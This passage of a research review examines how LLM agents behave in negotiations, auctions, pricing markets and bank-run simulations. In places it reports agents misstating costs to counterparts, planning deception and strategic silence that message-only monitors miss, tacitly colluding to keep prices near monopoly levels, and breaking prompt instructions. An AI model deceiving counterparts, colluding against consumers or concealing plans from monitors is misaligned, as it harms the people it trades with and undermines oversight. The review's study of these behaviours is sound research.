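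When the agents knew only the total time, they reached agreement in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%). When each message also came with the seconds remaining, they agreed in 97 of 300 (32%). When a limit of five to nine messages replaced the clock, they agreed in at least 98% of cases. The broad pattern also appeared with other models and in a second negotiation scenario.

The agents had enough time to reach a deal. When limited to five messages, they almost always reached one. Their messages averaged 93 words when they knew only the total, so five would have taken about 186 seconds, well within even the shortest time limit.

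Showing agents the time left mainly made them accept more offers. The odds that an agent would accept a given offer were about six times higher, after allowing for the deadline and for how good the offer was. What the agents offered and how much they wrote barely changed. Without a visible clock, many agents turned down offers they would have accepted had they known the time left, so their refusals don't necessarily mean they preferred no deal to a poor one.

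Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the agents are weak at tracking time, not at strategy, but that can't be the whole explanation, because two-thirds of pairs still failed when they could see the time remaining. An agent with a message limit can tell exactly when its last chance has come, while an agent with a time limit must also judge whether there is time for one more long message and a reply. Some of the models that played *The Mind* also seemed to count turns instead of time. Developers can avoid much of the problem by setting a message limit as well as a time limit.

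### Holding out by choice or by habit

As in most experiments on LLM agents, the software decided who went first, so none of these results show whether an agent knows when opening would help it. A test of that would have to let each agent choose between opening and asking the other to name a price. It could also vary how much each side knows about the item's value, since that affected whether opening helped in the human experiments.

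In Liang and Xu's experiment, agents held out for less time when delay reduced the value of a deal more, as expected if they were delaying strategically. Negotiations lasted an average of 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9, but 2.63 when the buyer's fell to 0.4. Without discounting, the average rose to 4.02. Agents that always conceded at the same pace would not produce this pattern, so these agents had some control over how long they held out.

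Still, much of the delay gained the agents nothing. After discounting, they kept only 66% of the possible gains, compared with 96% under the theory. When GPT-5.2 reasoned for longer before each move, it reached agreement in fewer rounds and the buyer's share did not measurably change. So at least some of its usual extra rounds did not win either side a larger share.

Some agents may have gained at their opponent's expense by holding out. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, negotiations took 2.46 rounds and the seller earned an average of 931. With the roles reversed, they took 2.03 rounds and GPT-5-mini earned 680 as the seller. Liang and Xu credit GPT-5.2's willingness to delay, but both the buyer and the seller changed, so the comparison doesn't show which agent caused the extra rounds or whether those rounds caused the higher profit.

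Other results look more like habit. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four LLMs, including in six scenarios that gave one side more bargaining power. People adapted to the situation and to what they inferred about their opponent. The models opened at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible and then aimed for fixed points, however strong their position was. A buyer like this might hold out for a long time whether or not it had anything to gain from waiting.

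Weaker models sometimes failed to follow any coherent plan. In one AgoraBench negotiation, a GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480, cut its offer to $475 and then $450, and then went back to $480. In Liang and Xu's experiment, one side accepted a loss in 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations, although the prompt had told both sides to refuse such deals. This never happened when GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3-Max negotiated with a copy of itself.

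Strong pressure from an opponent can lead an agent to concede too much. In a third of the cases in the bilateral-trade study, no price could benefit both sides, so the right choice was to walk away. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 still sold below its reservation price in 11.5% of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. When o3 negotiated against a copy of itself, it never sold below its reservation price in these cases.

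How long an agent holds out also depends on the company deploying it, which can tell the agent that delay costs more or less than it really does. In Rubinstein's model, a bargainer should always exaggerate their patience if the opponent will believe it, because this wins a larger share and causes no delay. Liang and Xu tested this by changing the discount factor in the prompts, which both agents could see, while calculating the company's profit from its true cost of delay.

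For sellers, the advice was partly right. When their company's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average if the prompt gave it as 0.9. Buyers were less predictable. When the true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more as buyers if the prompt understated their patience.

The best stated factor for buyers also depended on who opened. When the seller opened, buyers did best on average with 0.7, whether their demand was high or low. When the buyer opened, low-demand buyers did best with 0.9, while high-demand buyers earned about the same with 0.7 or 0.9.

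Instructions mattered less in a different kind of market, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which Claude agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees. When Anthropic reran the trading many times with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The two results may be compatible, because a discount factor not only suggests a style of bargaining but also changes how much the agent believes it will earn from a later deal.

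## What do an agent's offers, delays and silences give away?

An agent that holds out for another round also gives the other side another offer to study. Observers may use the agent's words, offers, refusals and delays to infer private facts, such as its reservation price or how badly it needs a deal. This is called information leakage.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Suppose Ann's agent is buying health insurance from Ben, and her budget is either 3,000 or 4,000, each equally likely. Ben asks for 2,900. He knows from experience that buyers with the smaller budget refuse this price 80% of the time, while buyers with the larger budget refuse it 40% of the time. If Ann's agent refuses, the smaller budget is twice as likely as the larger one. If it accepts, the larger budget is three times as likely as the smaller one. If both kinds of buyer refused equally often, Ben would learn nothing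 about Ann's budget from either reply.

Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, describes four channels through which a negotiating agent can leak its limit:

- **Response timing:** a quick or slow reply may show urgency, or how close an offer is to the limit.
- **The shape of the concession path:** offers that level off suggest that the agent is running out of room.
- **The size of concessions:** large steps suggest that there is still a wide gap between the current offer and the limit.
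- **Convergence:** the number of rounds, and the way the offers settle, show how tight the limit is.

In Rani's example, Ann's agent offers 2,600, then 2,850, then 2,950. The first rise is 250 and the second is 100, or 0.4 times as much. If the rises keep shrinking at that rate, the next ones will be 40, 16 and so on, adding up to about 67. Ben would therefore estimate her budget at about 3,017, close to the actual 3,000. Encrypting the budget would not have stopped him, because he could estimate it from her offers alone.

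Two rises don't establish a pattern, though. If Ben assumed each rise would be 150 smaller than the last, he would expect Ann to stop at 2,950. A buyer with a budget of 4,000 could also make the same three offers to seem poorer, much as ordinary players imitate obstinate ones in Abreu and Gul's bargaining model. The inference is most reliable when the agent follows a fixed formula and doesn't adjust it for observers.

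### Hiding a budget behind random offers

Rani measures leakage with differential privacy, a standard developed for databases. It compares any two budgets, θ and θ′, that are no more than a chosen distance apart. For every set S of offer sequences that an observer might see, it requires that

Pr(S if the budget is θ) ≤ e^ε × Pr(S if the budget is θ′) + δ.

Here δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero, any behaviour can be at most e^ε times as likely under one budget as under the other. In the example with two budgets, the largest ratio is 3, for accepting, so ε is about 1.1. If ε were also zero, the agent's behaviour would reveal nothing about its budget.

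To test an attack, Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations by buyers with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Each buyer followed a formula that raised its offers until they reached its full budget in the last round. Three machine-learning programs trained on these negotiations and then guessed the budgets in new ones. A guess counted as correct if it was within about $300 of the true budget, or 5% of the range. The programs were right 82–83% of the time, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle of the range.

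The defence adds a random amount to each offer, with more noise in early rounds than in late ones, and caps each offer at the budget. This lowered the attackers' accuracy to between 32% and 40%. It also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4% and made negotiations about 43% longer.

The buyer's final price rose from 89.0% to 90.8% of the budget. Rani reports this as a slight improvement in the quality of the deals, but a higher price is worse for a buyer. With a budget of 3,000, Ann would pay about 2,724 instead of 2,670 and lose roughly a sixth of her saving. With the most noise Rani tested, the attackers' average accuracy fell to 26.5%, but the buyer paid 95.4% of the budget.

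The protection may also be weaker than it looks. The main attackers had trained only on negotiations without noise. Another attacker, which adapted to the defence, was only slightly more accurate (34.1% against 32.5%), but the study tested no other adaptive attacks. The noise is smallest in the last round, when the formula offers the whole budget. By Rani's own formula, ε for that round alone is 20, so the formal guarantee would allow some offers to be almost 500 million times as likely under one budget as under another. Rani acknowledges that the total ε may be large and relies on the measured accuracy of the attacks instead. The defence randomises only the offers, so an observer could still learn from response times.

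This experiment shows how much information a fixed formula can leak. It used no language model, and an LLM agent might leak more or less.

### What LLM agents notice and what they blurt out

Rani's attackers learned from thousands of past negotiations, whereas an LLM agent often has only a few offers and messages to go on. *TERMS-Bench* tests how well 13 LLM agents infer a programmed counterpart's reservation price, urgency and bargaining stance. To separate poor inference from poor bargaining, it repeats negotiations after giving the agent either the best possible estimate of these hidden facts or the facts themselves. The strongest agents closed nearly every deal that could benefit both sides, but differed in how well they used cues and how accurate their beliefs were.

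An agent may know what the other side wants and still not benefit from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents their partner's preferences in negotiations over several issues. The agents described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. They often gave the partner something it valued without asking for something they valued in return. Leaking preferences to such an agent may therefore do less harm than leaking them to a program built to exploit them.

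Sometimes an agent states its limit openly, so the other side doesn't have to infer it. In the simulated house sale in *LLM Rationalis?*, published in December 2025, the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay up to $235,000. Sellers running on GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often disclosed their minimum early. All three are small models, far weaker than the best of December 2026. *LLM Rationalis?* says these disclosures violated the sellers' instructions, but it doesn't report how many there were, and none of the prompts it prints forbids disclosure.

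The median price was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano, compared with $230,000 for people. Sellers disclosing their limits may not explain the lower prices, because the buyer prompts printed in the study set a target of $225,000, which is also the seller's minimum. A buyer could have pushed for that price without learning anything from the seller. GPT-4o-mini's sellers also settled at $225,000, although the study does not list them among those that disclosed their limit in conversation.

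### Exact information helps whoever makes the offer

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave agents the private facts directly and measured the effect. Depending on the condition, agents learned nothing specific about the others, received a coarse hint, or saw everyone's exact values and costs. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, all at low reasoning effort. In the main experiments, each model dealt with copies of itself.

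In the bargaining experiment, a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a higher private value tried to agree on a price. From the coarse hint, they learned only that a profitable price existed. They could exchange two, four or six messages, and the last had to be an acceptance or a rejection.

With two messages, the agent that opens makes the only offer. If it knows the other side's limit, it should demand almost everything, and if it doesn't, it has to leave some margin. The responder gains little from knowing the opener's limit, because it can only say yes or no. GPT-5.1 behaved much like this. The table shows the seller's average share of the gains when the two sides agreed:

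| | Seller opens | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, two messages, coarse hint | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.1, two messages, exact information | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1, six messages, exact information | 74.5% | 32.6% |
| Grok 4.7, six messages, exact information | 98.7% | 17.4% |

Erdogan and colleagues also gave the seller exact information and the buyer none. In two-message negotiations that the seller opened, all ten models earned more as sellers than when both sides had the coarse hint. When the buyer opened, nine of them earned the same or less. That may be partly because the buyers no longer knew that a profitable price existed.

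The study describes the opener's larger share as a first-mover advantage, but the opener could also make the last offer. Every message limit was even, so in a six-message negotiation the opener could make a final offer in the fifth message, which the other side had to accept or get nothing. There was no penalty for delay, so in theory an opener with exact information could wait until then and demand nearly everything.

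GPT-5.1 sometimes did something similar. With exact information, it made a fifth-message offer in 17 of 30 negotiations and demanded more than before in 13 of them. With the coarse hint, it made such an offer in 5 of 30 and raised its demand in 2 of those. With an odd message limit, the other agent would make the last offer, which would show how much of the advantage comes from moving first.

Exact information did not always make the outcome more lopsided. Erdogan and colleagues scored each six-message negotiation from 0 (no deal, or one side taking everything) to 1 (an equal split). When models got exact information instead of the hint, seven of the ten improved, including GPT-6 Sol, whose average rose from 0.71 to 0.83. Grok 4.7's average fell from 0.71 to 0.17, even though it reached a deal every time.

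### How full disclosure can prevent a trade

The largest losses came in an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer submitted one bid and each seller one asking price, all at the same time. The rules matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A matched pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. The coarse hint ranked the buyers by value and the sellers by cost. The table shows how much of the maximum possible gain the agents achieved:

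| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

All ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse with exact information. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but too many bids fell short of the asking price.

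Suppose an item is worth 80 to Ann and costs Ben 40 to supply. If each knows the other's number, Ann may bid 45 because Ben would still profit, and Ben may ask for 75 because Ann would still profit. They then fail to trade, although a price of 60 would have earned each of them 20. With just these two players, any price from 40 to 80 is an equilibrium if both name it, but Ann prefers the low prices and Ben the high ones. This is the same problem they faced when choosing between the ballet and the boxing without seeing each other's choice.

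The pattern of losses fits this explanation. Nine models completed fewer trades with exact information in markets where even the smallest gain from a worthwhile trade was large, while several completed more where that smallest gain was small. In theory, letting one side move first should help. If Ben had to post his price before Ann replied, he would ask for slightly less than 80 and she would accept. The trade would no longer be missed, but Ben would get almost all of the gain.

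Erdogan and colleagues also had agents swap goods that they valued differently. With two kinds of goods, exact information reduced GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. GPT-6 Sol's agents made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. With ten kinds of goods, good trades were harder to find, and exact information increased the gains of nine models.

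One alternative is to give the exact values to a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues had a third copy of the model propose trades that both agents could accept or reject. When this mediator had full information, total gains came close to the maximum for the four models tested. But the mediator was also told to maximise the total, and that instruction may explain as much of the improvement as who held the information.

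The agents could also mislead each other about their limits. In one negotiation without any disclosure, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. In its private explanation, the seller had calculated that 25 would earn it 2.6. The buyer concluded that the seller's cost was probably above 25 and raised its offer only to 26. The seller refused, and both lost a profitable deal. Erdogan and colleagues caution that this single case doesn't establish an intent to deceive.

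### Is silence strategic?

An agent can also keep a secret by saying nothing. Shi, Zhang and colleagues looked for this in a simulated settlement (*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, ICML 2026). Shi's master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception* (2026), describes the experiment in more detail.

Four agents running on GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort gathered food, water and gold from four regions for ten rounds. Their settlement used up one food and one water each round and died if it ran out of either. Agents could see only what happened in their own region. Each round, every agent wrote a private plan, could send one public and one private message, and then acted. In 50 games, all four agents aimed to keep the settlement alive. In another 50, each aimed to end with the most resources, and in the last 50 the agents had a mixture of goals.

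A message counted as deceptive if it claimed something the sender had not personally seen, said nothing had happened when something had, or used vague words to play down what the sender saw. This definition is so broad that an agent would count as deceptive for accurately passing on another agent's news about a region it had never visited itself.

GPT-5.4 judged whether each round involved premeditated deception. A round counted if the agent's private plan showed an intent to deceive and its later actions matched that intent. Planning to withhold information and then staying silent also counted.

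| | All cooperative | Mixed goals | All competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Deceptive share of messages | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Rounds with premeditated deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Share of those rounds with no deceptive message | 61.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% |

Cooperative agents sent more deceptive messages than competitive agents did, mostly unplanned claims that were false or second-hand. Competitive agents said less and planned to withhold more information. A monitor that checked only their messages would miss most of the deception they planned.

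The results looked different when the rules required a public announcement. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had agents state a private plan, announce an action and then act. In the conditions with the most deception, when agents departed from their announcements, they had already planned to do so in over 90% of cases. Agents that have to say something may deceive by making a false promise instead of staying silent, although the two studies used different games and models.

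Silence is strategic only if an agent keeps quiet in order to gain something. The best evidence that agents do this comes from comparing cooperative and competitive agents whose instructions differed only in their goals. The competitive agents had about five times as many premeditated rounds. In a related run with GPT-5.4-mini, a competitive agent planned to take the last food if it could and to keep "detailed resource timing private", and then sent no message.

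But the prompt encouraged such plans. It instructed agents to consider what was in their interest "to share or keep private", and to include in the plan what they "will/won't share". Every agent saw that wording, so it can't explain the difference between the goals, but it may have raised all the rates. The ICML paper's claim that its prompts make no reference to deception or strategy is therefore misleading.

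A bigger problem is that the judge saw the agent's plan and a label for its behaviour, but not what the agent had observed. An agent that found nothing, planned to share nothing and sent no message could count as deceiving the others, even though it had nothing to hide. The rates also depend on how the researchers measured them. An appendix to the thesis gives a premeditation rate of 42.35%, instead of 24.65%, for what appear to be the same competitive games.

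The agents' goals clearly affected how much they said and how often they planned to withhold information. But the experiment doesn't show how often they had anything worth withholding, so some agents may have been silent only because they had no reason to talk. The simulation recorded what each agent saw, so the researchers could check whether competitive agents were more likely to go quiet after finding gold than after finding nothing. If they were, other agents could learn to treat a rival's silence as a sign that it had probably found something.

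## Do agents rush or hold back in markets?

Most markets, unlike the simultaneous auction in the last section, let buyers and sellers choose when to act. The market's rules largely determine how much they gain or lose by acting slightly earlier or later. In experiments, LLM agents have rushed to buy a meal and to withdraw money from a bank, but have held back in auctions with a fixed closing time.

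### Shopping: buying the first thing on offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market with LLM agents acting for buyers and sellers. A buyer's agent receives a request, such as flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives formal proposals and pays for one. Proposals arrive whenever the sellers' agents send them, so the buyer's agent can pay for the first or wait for more.

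In this market, a meal is worth twice the average price of its items if it meets every requirement and nothing if it misses any, but the customer pays either way. Suppose the prices of suitable meals are spread evenly between 8 and 12. On average, Ann pays 10 if her agent takes the first suitable offer and 9 if it waits for three and takes the cheapest. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs her less than 1.

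The agents rarely waited. Bansal and colleagues found that agents receiving three proposals paid for the first 60–100% of the time and seldom for the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought the first every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest bias when hiring contractors, choosing the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. All these models are from 2025 or earlier.

Bansal and colleagues report that agents' bias toward the first proposal gives response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. But the figure compares how often agents chose the first proposal with how often they chose the third, so it measures only the advantage of being early. Weighing speed against quality would require a test between a quick, poor offer and a slow, good one, and they report none. If the competing offers were equally good, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. GPT-4.1's ratio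 of 4.5 also falls outside the stated range.

A related test suggests that the agents can compare offers when they see them together. When three identical businesses appeared in one list of search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. So their bias towards the first proposal probably comes from acting before the others arrive.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this haste hurts customers. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more results talk to more unsuitable businesses, which makes a bad early proposal more likely. The longer lists may also simply have confused the agents.

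A seller that always answered first would have won at least 60% of these customers, compared with a third if buyers had chosen among three sellers at random. This rewards sellers for buying faster systems and for sending a proposal before they know what the customer needs. A fast seller might also be able to charge more, since the buyer may never see a cheaper offer. The sellers in the experiment did not learn from their sales, so the experiment doesn't show how far sellers would take these strategies. A platform could reduce the reward for speed by holding proposals for a minute and delivering them together.

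### Auctions: waiting for the close

An eBay auction ends at a fixed time. Each bidder enters the most they would pay, and the site raises their bid only as much as needed to keep them in the lead. If everyone enters their true limit, the highest bidder wins and pays about the second-highest limit, so the timing of bids shouldn't matter. Yet Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels reported in 2002 that many eBay bidders waited until the last minute. Late bidding was less common on Amazon's auction site, where a late bid extended the auction.

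Suppose Ann and Ben are bidding on a lamp, and Ann would pay up to 100 and Ben up to 90. Ben bids only enough to lead, and raises his bid if someone outbids him. He is now leading at 50. If Ann bids 100 a day before the close, Ben raises his bid to 90, so she wins at about 90 and gains about 10. If she bids 100 in the last few seconds, he has no time to respond, so she pays just over 50 and gains almost 50. Even if one late bid in ten failed to get through, she would still gain about 45 on average.

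If Ben had entered 90 at the start, waiting would have gained Ann nothing, and she might have missed the close. Bidding late therefore helps against people who bid in small steps. It can also help an expert, because others could infer from an expert's early bid that an item is valuable. An automatic extension removes most of these benefits, because the other bidders always get time to respond.

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested how closing rules affect GPT-4o's bidding in an eBay-style market. In the September 2026 version, 63% of the decisive bids came in the last scheduled period when the auction closed at a fixed time, compared with 7% when late bids extended the auction.

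The rule thus shifted the agents' timing in the same direction as people's. But part of the drop could be mechanical, because a late bid under the extension rule gives others time to reply, and the reply may decide the auction after the last scheduled period. GPT-4o's training data also probably included a lot of advice about last-minute bidding on eBay, so the result doesn't show that the model worked out the strategy itself.

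Shah and colleagues recommend using such simulations to rank auction rules, but not to predict the size of an effect. In auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people tend to bid more than an item is worth to them, while GPT-4o tends to bid less. A reasoning model, GPT-5-mini, bid almost exactly as theory predicts in several other auctions, but the result on closing rules comes only from GPT-4o.

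### The advantage of a last look

A late bidder may have fresher information about the item and may also have seen the other bids. *Latency Advantages in Common-Value Auctions* (Moallemi, Pai and Robinson, 2025) shows that a bidder can profit from fresher information even without seeing the other bids. Suppose an item is worth the same to Ann and Ben, with any value from 0 to 100 equally likely. Ann bids before anyone knows the value, and Ben bids after learning it. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid.

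If Ben can't see Ann's bid, he bids half the item's value in equilibrium. Ann picks a random number from 0 to 100 and bids half of that. If she bids 30, she wins only when the item is worth less than 60, because otherwise Ben bids more. The items she wins at that price are worth 30 on average, so she breaks even. She has to randomise, because if Ben could predict her bid, he would offer a cent more.

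If Ben can see Ann's bid, he beats it by a cent whenever the item is worth more. Ann then wins only when she overpays, so she does best to stay out, and Ben gets the item for almost nothing.

| | Ben can't see Ann's bid | Ben can see Ann's bid |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's average gain | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's average gain | 16.7 | 50 |
| Seller's average revenue | 33.3 | 0 |

A minimum price would protect the seller from losing everything. Moallemi and colleagues also calculate how much Ben gains from a little extra delay when the item's market price keeps changing. The more he gains, the more he will spend to be able to bid last.

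In trading, a "last look" is the chance to respond after seeing other offers. In *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets*, Mazorra, Pan and Schlegel (2026) ask when a seller would leak slower bidders' offers to faster bidders, giving the faster ones a last look. In their model, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them, and the winner pays their own bid. The seller gains nothing by leaking to a single fast bidder, who could bid slightly more than the best slower bidder. With two or more fast bidders, the seller wants to leak, because those bidders must also outbid each other.

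Even then, a seller that could commit in advance would do best by committing to leak no bids. If all bidders are equally fast, sharing bids during the auction achieves little, because they all bid too late for the seller to pass their bids on. Mazorra and colleagues study auctions on the blockchain Ethereum, but an LLM agent selling an item could have the same incentive to pass one buyer's offer to another.

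When news changes what a share is worth, traders on stock exchanges usually race to buy or sell at the old price before others withdraw their offers. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions as a remedy in 2015. The exchange collects sealed orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then processes them together at a single price.

Suppose Ann reacts to news a millisecond faster than Ben. If the exchange handles orders one by one, she wins every race. If it runs a batch auction every 100 milliseconds, her lead matters only when news arrives just before a batch closes, which happens about 1% of the time. Otherwise both orders reach the same batch, and she and Ben compete on price.

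Each batch still has a closing time, so a trader who can submit closer to it has fresher information, as Ben did in the example above. Shorter batches give the market less time to change, but each batch must be long enough for slower agents to respond. Batches lasting a tenth of a second would not offset a lead of several seconds, like the one GPT-5.6 Terra had over Grok 4.6 in Four Bridges.

### Pricing: who goes high first?

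Sellers who set prices repeatedly have to decide who will risk a high price first. In price competition, the seller who follows usually does better, especially when the products are identical, because a slightly lower price then wins every customer.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied such a market, mostly with agents built on Gemini 3 Flash. In one run, the first agent read the full record of past prices and posted a new price each period. The second read a summary and gave probabilities for different prices, and the software used them to draw one. Each agent could see the other's past prices. The highest allowed price was 0.36, and strong competition would have pushed the price down to about 0.13 or less.

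Prices were low and unstable for about 45 periods, and then both agents raised them to the top of the range. In the last 100 of the 300 periods, the first agent always charged 0.36. The second charged the same price two-thirds of the time and one price step less the rest of the time. They split the customers when their prices matched, and the second agent got all of them when it charged less, so it earned about two-thirds of the profit. Together, the agents earned 98% of what a monopolist would have made.

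The first agent led in that it held a high price its rival could exploit. It wasn't committed to that price, since it could change it every period, but starting a price war might have left it with less than its one-third share. Agents of this type often wrote in their plans that undercutting a rival now would lower the rival's future prices. Bichler and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reveal how a model made its decision.

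In another run, the second agent could not see its rival's prices, but it learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. It charged less than the leader in about three-quarters of the last 100 periods and earned 71% of the profit. The leader periodically cut its price to win back customers, then returned to a high price. The average market price was 0.26, lower than when both agents could see each other's prices but still about double the competitive level.

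Which agent earned most of the profit also varied with the model. In a different pairing, where both agents posted exact prices, the agent with summarised records earned 86% of the profit on Gemini 3 Flash. When the same two designs ran on GPT-5.6 Terra at medium reasoning effort, the agent with the full record earned 96%. These results each come from a single run, so they show what can happen but not how often.

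An agent that leads with a high price may eventually give up if its rival takes too much of the profit. One conventional learning algorithm kept its price a step or two below an LLM agent's high price and earned 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the LLM agent abandoned its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

Differences between models can make it easier to settle who leads. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) paired a 32-billion-parameter agent with a 14-billion-parameter one, both based on DeepSeek-R1. The larger agent set a high price and the smaller one followed. Their prices took longer to settle than those of two equally matched agents, but ended at a similar level, 21% above the competitive price compared with 22%. Other differences weakened collusion. Prices were only 10% above the competitive level when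 one agent gave less weight to future profits, and 7% when one had less access to market data.

### Pricing out of step

High prices can also arise without a leader, and then the timing of price changes matters more. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) studied pricing programs that learn by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each program estimates how much each action earns, usually chooses the one with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. In earlier studies, such programs changed prices simultaneously or in strict turns. Conjeaud and colleagues let them change prices at random times and varied how often those changes coincided.

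The simplest programs had no record of their rival's prices. They colluded when they changed prices at the same time, but hardly at all when each changed prices on its own schedule. If both are charging low prices, their estimates of what a low price earns fall together until both switch to a high price. They then earn more, so they keep the high price for a while. If only one is due to change, it raises its price alone and loses customers to the other, so the high price seems unprofitable.

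Programs that took their rival's current price into account could still collude when they changed prices at different times, keeping prices high and punishing cuts. Those given only the rival's average price since their own last change mostly failed to sustain high prices.

These results need not conflict with those of Bichler and colleagues, whose main agents chose prices in the same periods. Setting prices on separate schedules mainly disrupts programs that can reach a high price only by raising their prices at the same time. An LLM agent can hold a high price while its rival catches up. If it also sees the rival's current price, it resembles the Q-learning programs that colluded even when they set prices at different times.

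Separate clocks might help a leader by giving its rival time to see the high price and follow, or hurt it by letting the rival undercut it for a long time before it can respond. Bichler and colleagues tested agents that updated their plans only every 25 or 50 periods, and pairs of these ended up near the competitive price. But those agents also saw summarised records instead of their rival's prices, and further tests suggested that this difference in information mattered most. A clearer test would give LLM agents the same information and change only their clocks.

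Conjeaud and colleagues quote a pricing-software company that already advises sellers to take advantage of rivals' inactivity: "schedule your most aggressive moves during their off-hours". As with a last-second auction bid, the rival can't respond in time.

Evidence from petrol stations also suggests that timing matters. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most researchers link this rule to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany made prices easier for consumers to compare without requiring simultaneous changes, and competition increased. The two policies differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

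### Runs: leaving before the others do

An investor who fears that others will withdraw their money may want to get out first. Suppose 50 people each have 1 unit of money in a fund, and 30 of them can leave now and get their 1 unit back. The fund must sell assets quickly to pay them, so each withdrawal uses up 1.25 units. Everyone who stays gets an equal share of what remains and its earnings.

If the fund's assets grow by 20% and nobody leaves, each investor ends up with 1.20. If Ann stays while the other 29 leave, only 13.75 remains for 21 people. Her share is about 0.65, which grows to 0.79, so she should have left too. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are therefore both equilibria. Leaving is always best if the assets will shrink, and staying is always best if they will grow by more than about 53%. The right choice depends on what the others do only between those points.

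*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) compares Q-learning programs with LLM agents using a fund like this. When the return depended only on the strength of the economy, the Q-learning programs all switched from leaving to staying at about the same point, as if each expected the others to decide by tossing a coin. In the example, that point would be growth of about 12%.

The programs became much more cautious when the fund could fail completely. In one example, if nobody left, staying paid 2 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise. The average payoff of 1.60 was high enough that staying was best on average whatever the others did, but many of the programs still left.

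Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. In their programs, each new result counts for 10% of the updated estimate. If a program correctly estimates that staying is worth 1.60, five failures in a row lower the estimate to 0.94, less than the 1 it gets by leaving. It then leaves and usually learns nothing more about staying. The programs also experiment less over time, so they may never correct the estimate.

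*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compares this behaviour to a bank run, in which the programs trap each other in a harmful equilibrium. But an earlier draft by Anand and colleagues, from June 2025, shows that a program also withdrew too readily when it was the only one able to withdraw. It can't have been reacting to other programs leaving, so much of the apparent panic came from how the programs learned about risk.

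The LLM agents read a description of the payoffs and reasoned about what to do. The June 2025 draft used 4o-mini and o3-mini, two small OpenAI models far weaker than the best models of December 2026. In the later summary, LLM agents never left when the economy was strong, and the risk of complete failure barely affected them. In the middle range, where the right choice depends on what the others do, identical agents given the same instructions formed different beliefs and made different choices. Giving each agent a slightly different private estimate of the economy's strength made them agree more, as theory predicts.

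The Q-learning programs had learned from 500,000 rounds, while the LLM agents had at most a short record of earlier rounds. The comparison therefore reflects differences in experience as well as in how they make decisions. The investors also decided simultaneously, so none could wait to see whether others were leaving.

### Runs among LLM agents that can watch the bank

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had LLM agents play 15 bank depositors who could withdraw or stay in each of 12 rounds. They saw the bank's overall condition one round late, but not what other individual depositors had done. When the bank ran out of cash, it had to sell assets at a discount. If enough depositors stayed, the bank could survive, and those who stayed to the end would earn about 11%.

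The study tested seven recent models, each in five games with copies of itself. The bank failed in 27 of the 35 games (77%), including every game played by four of the models. DeepSeek's agents saved the bank in all five of their games.

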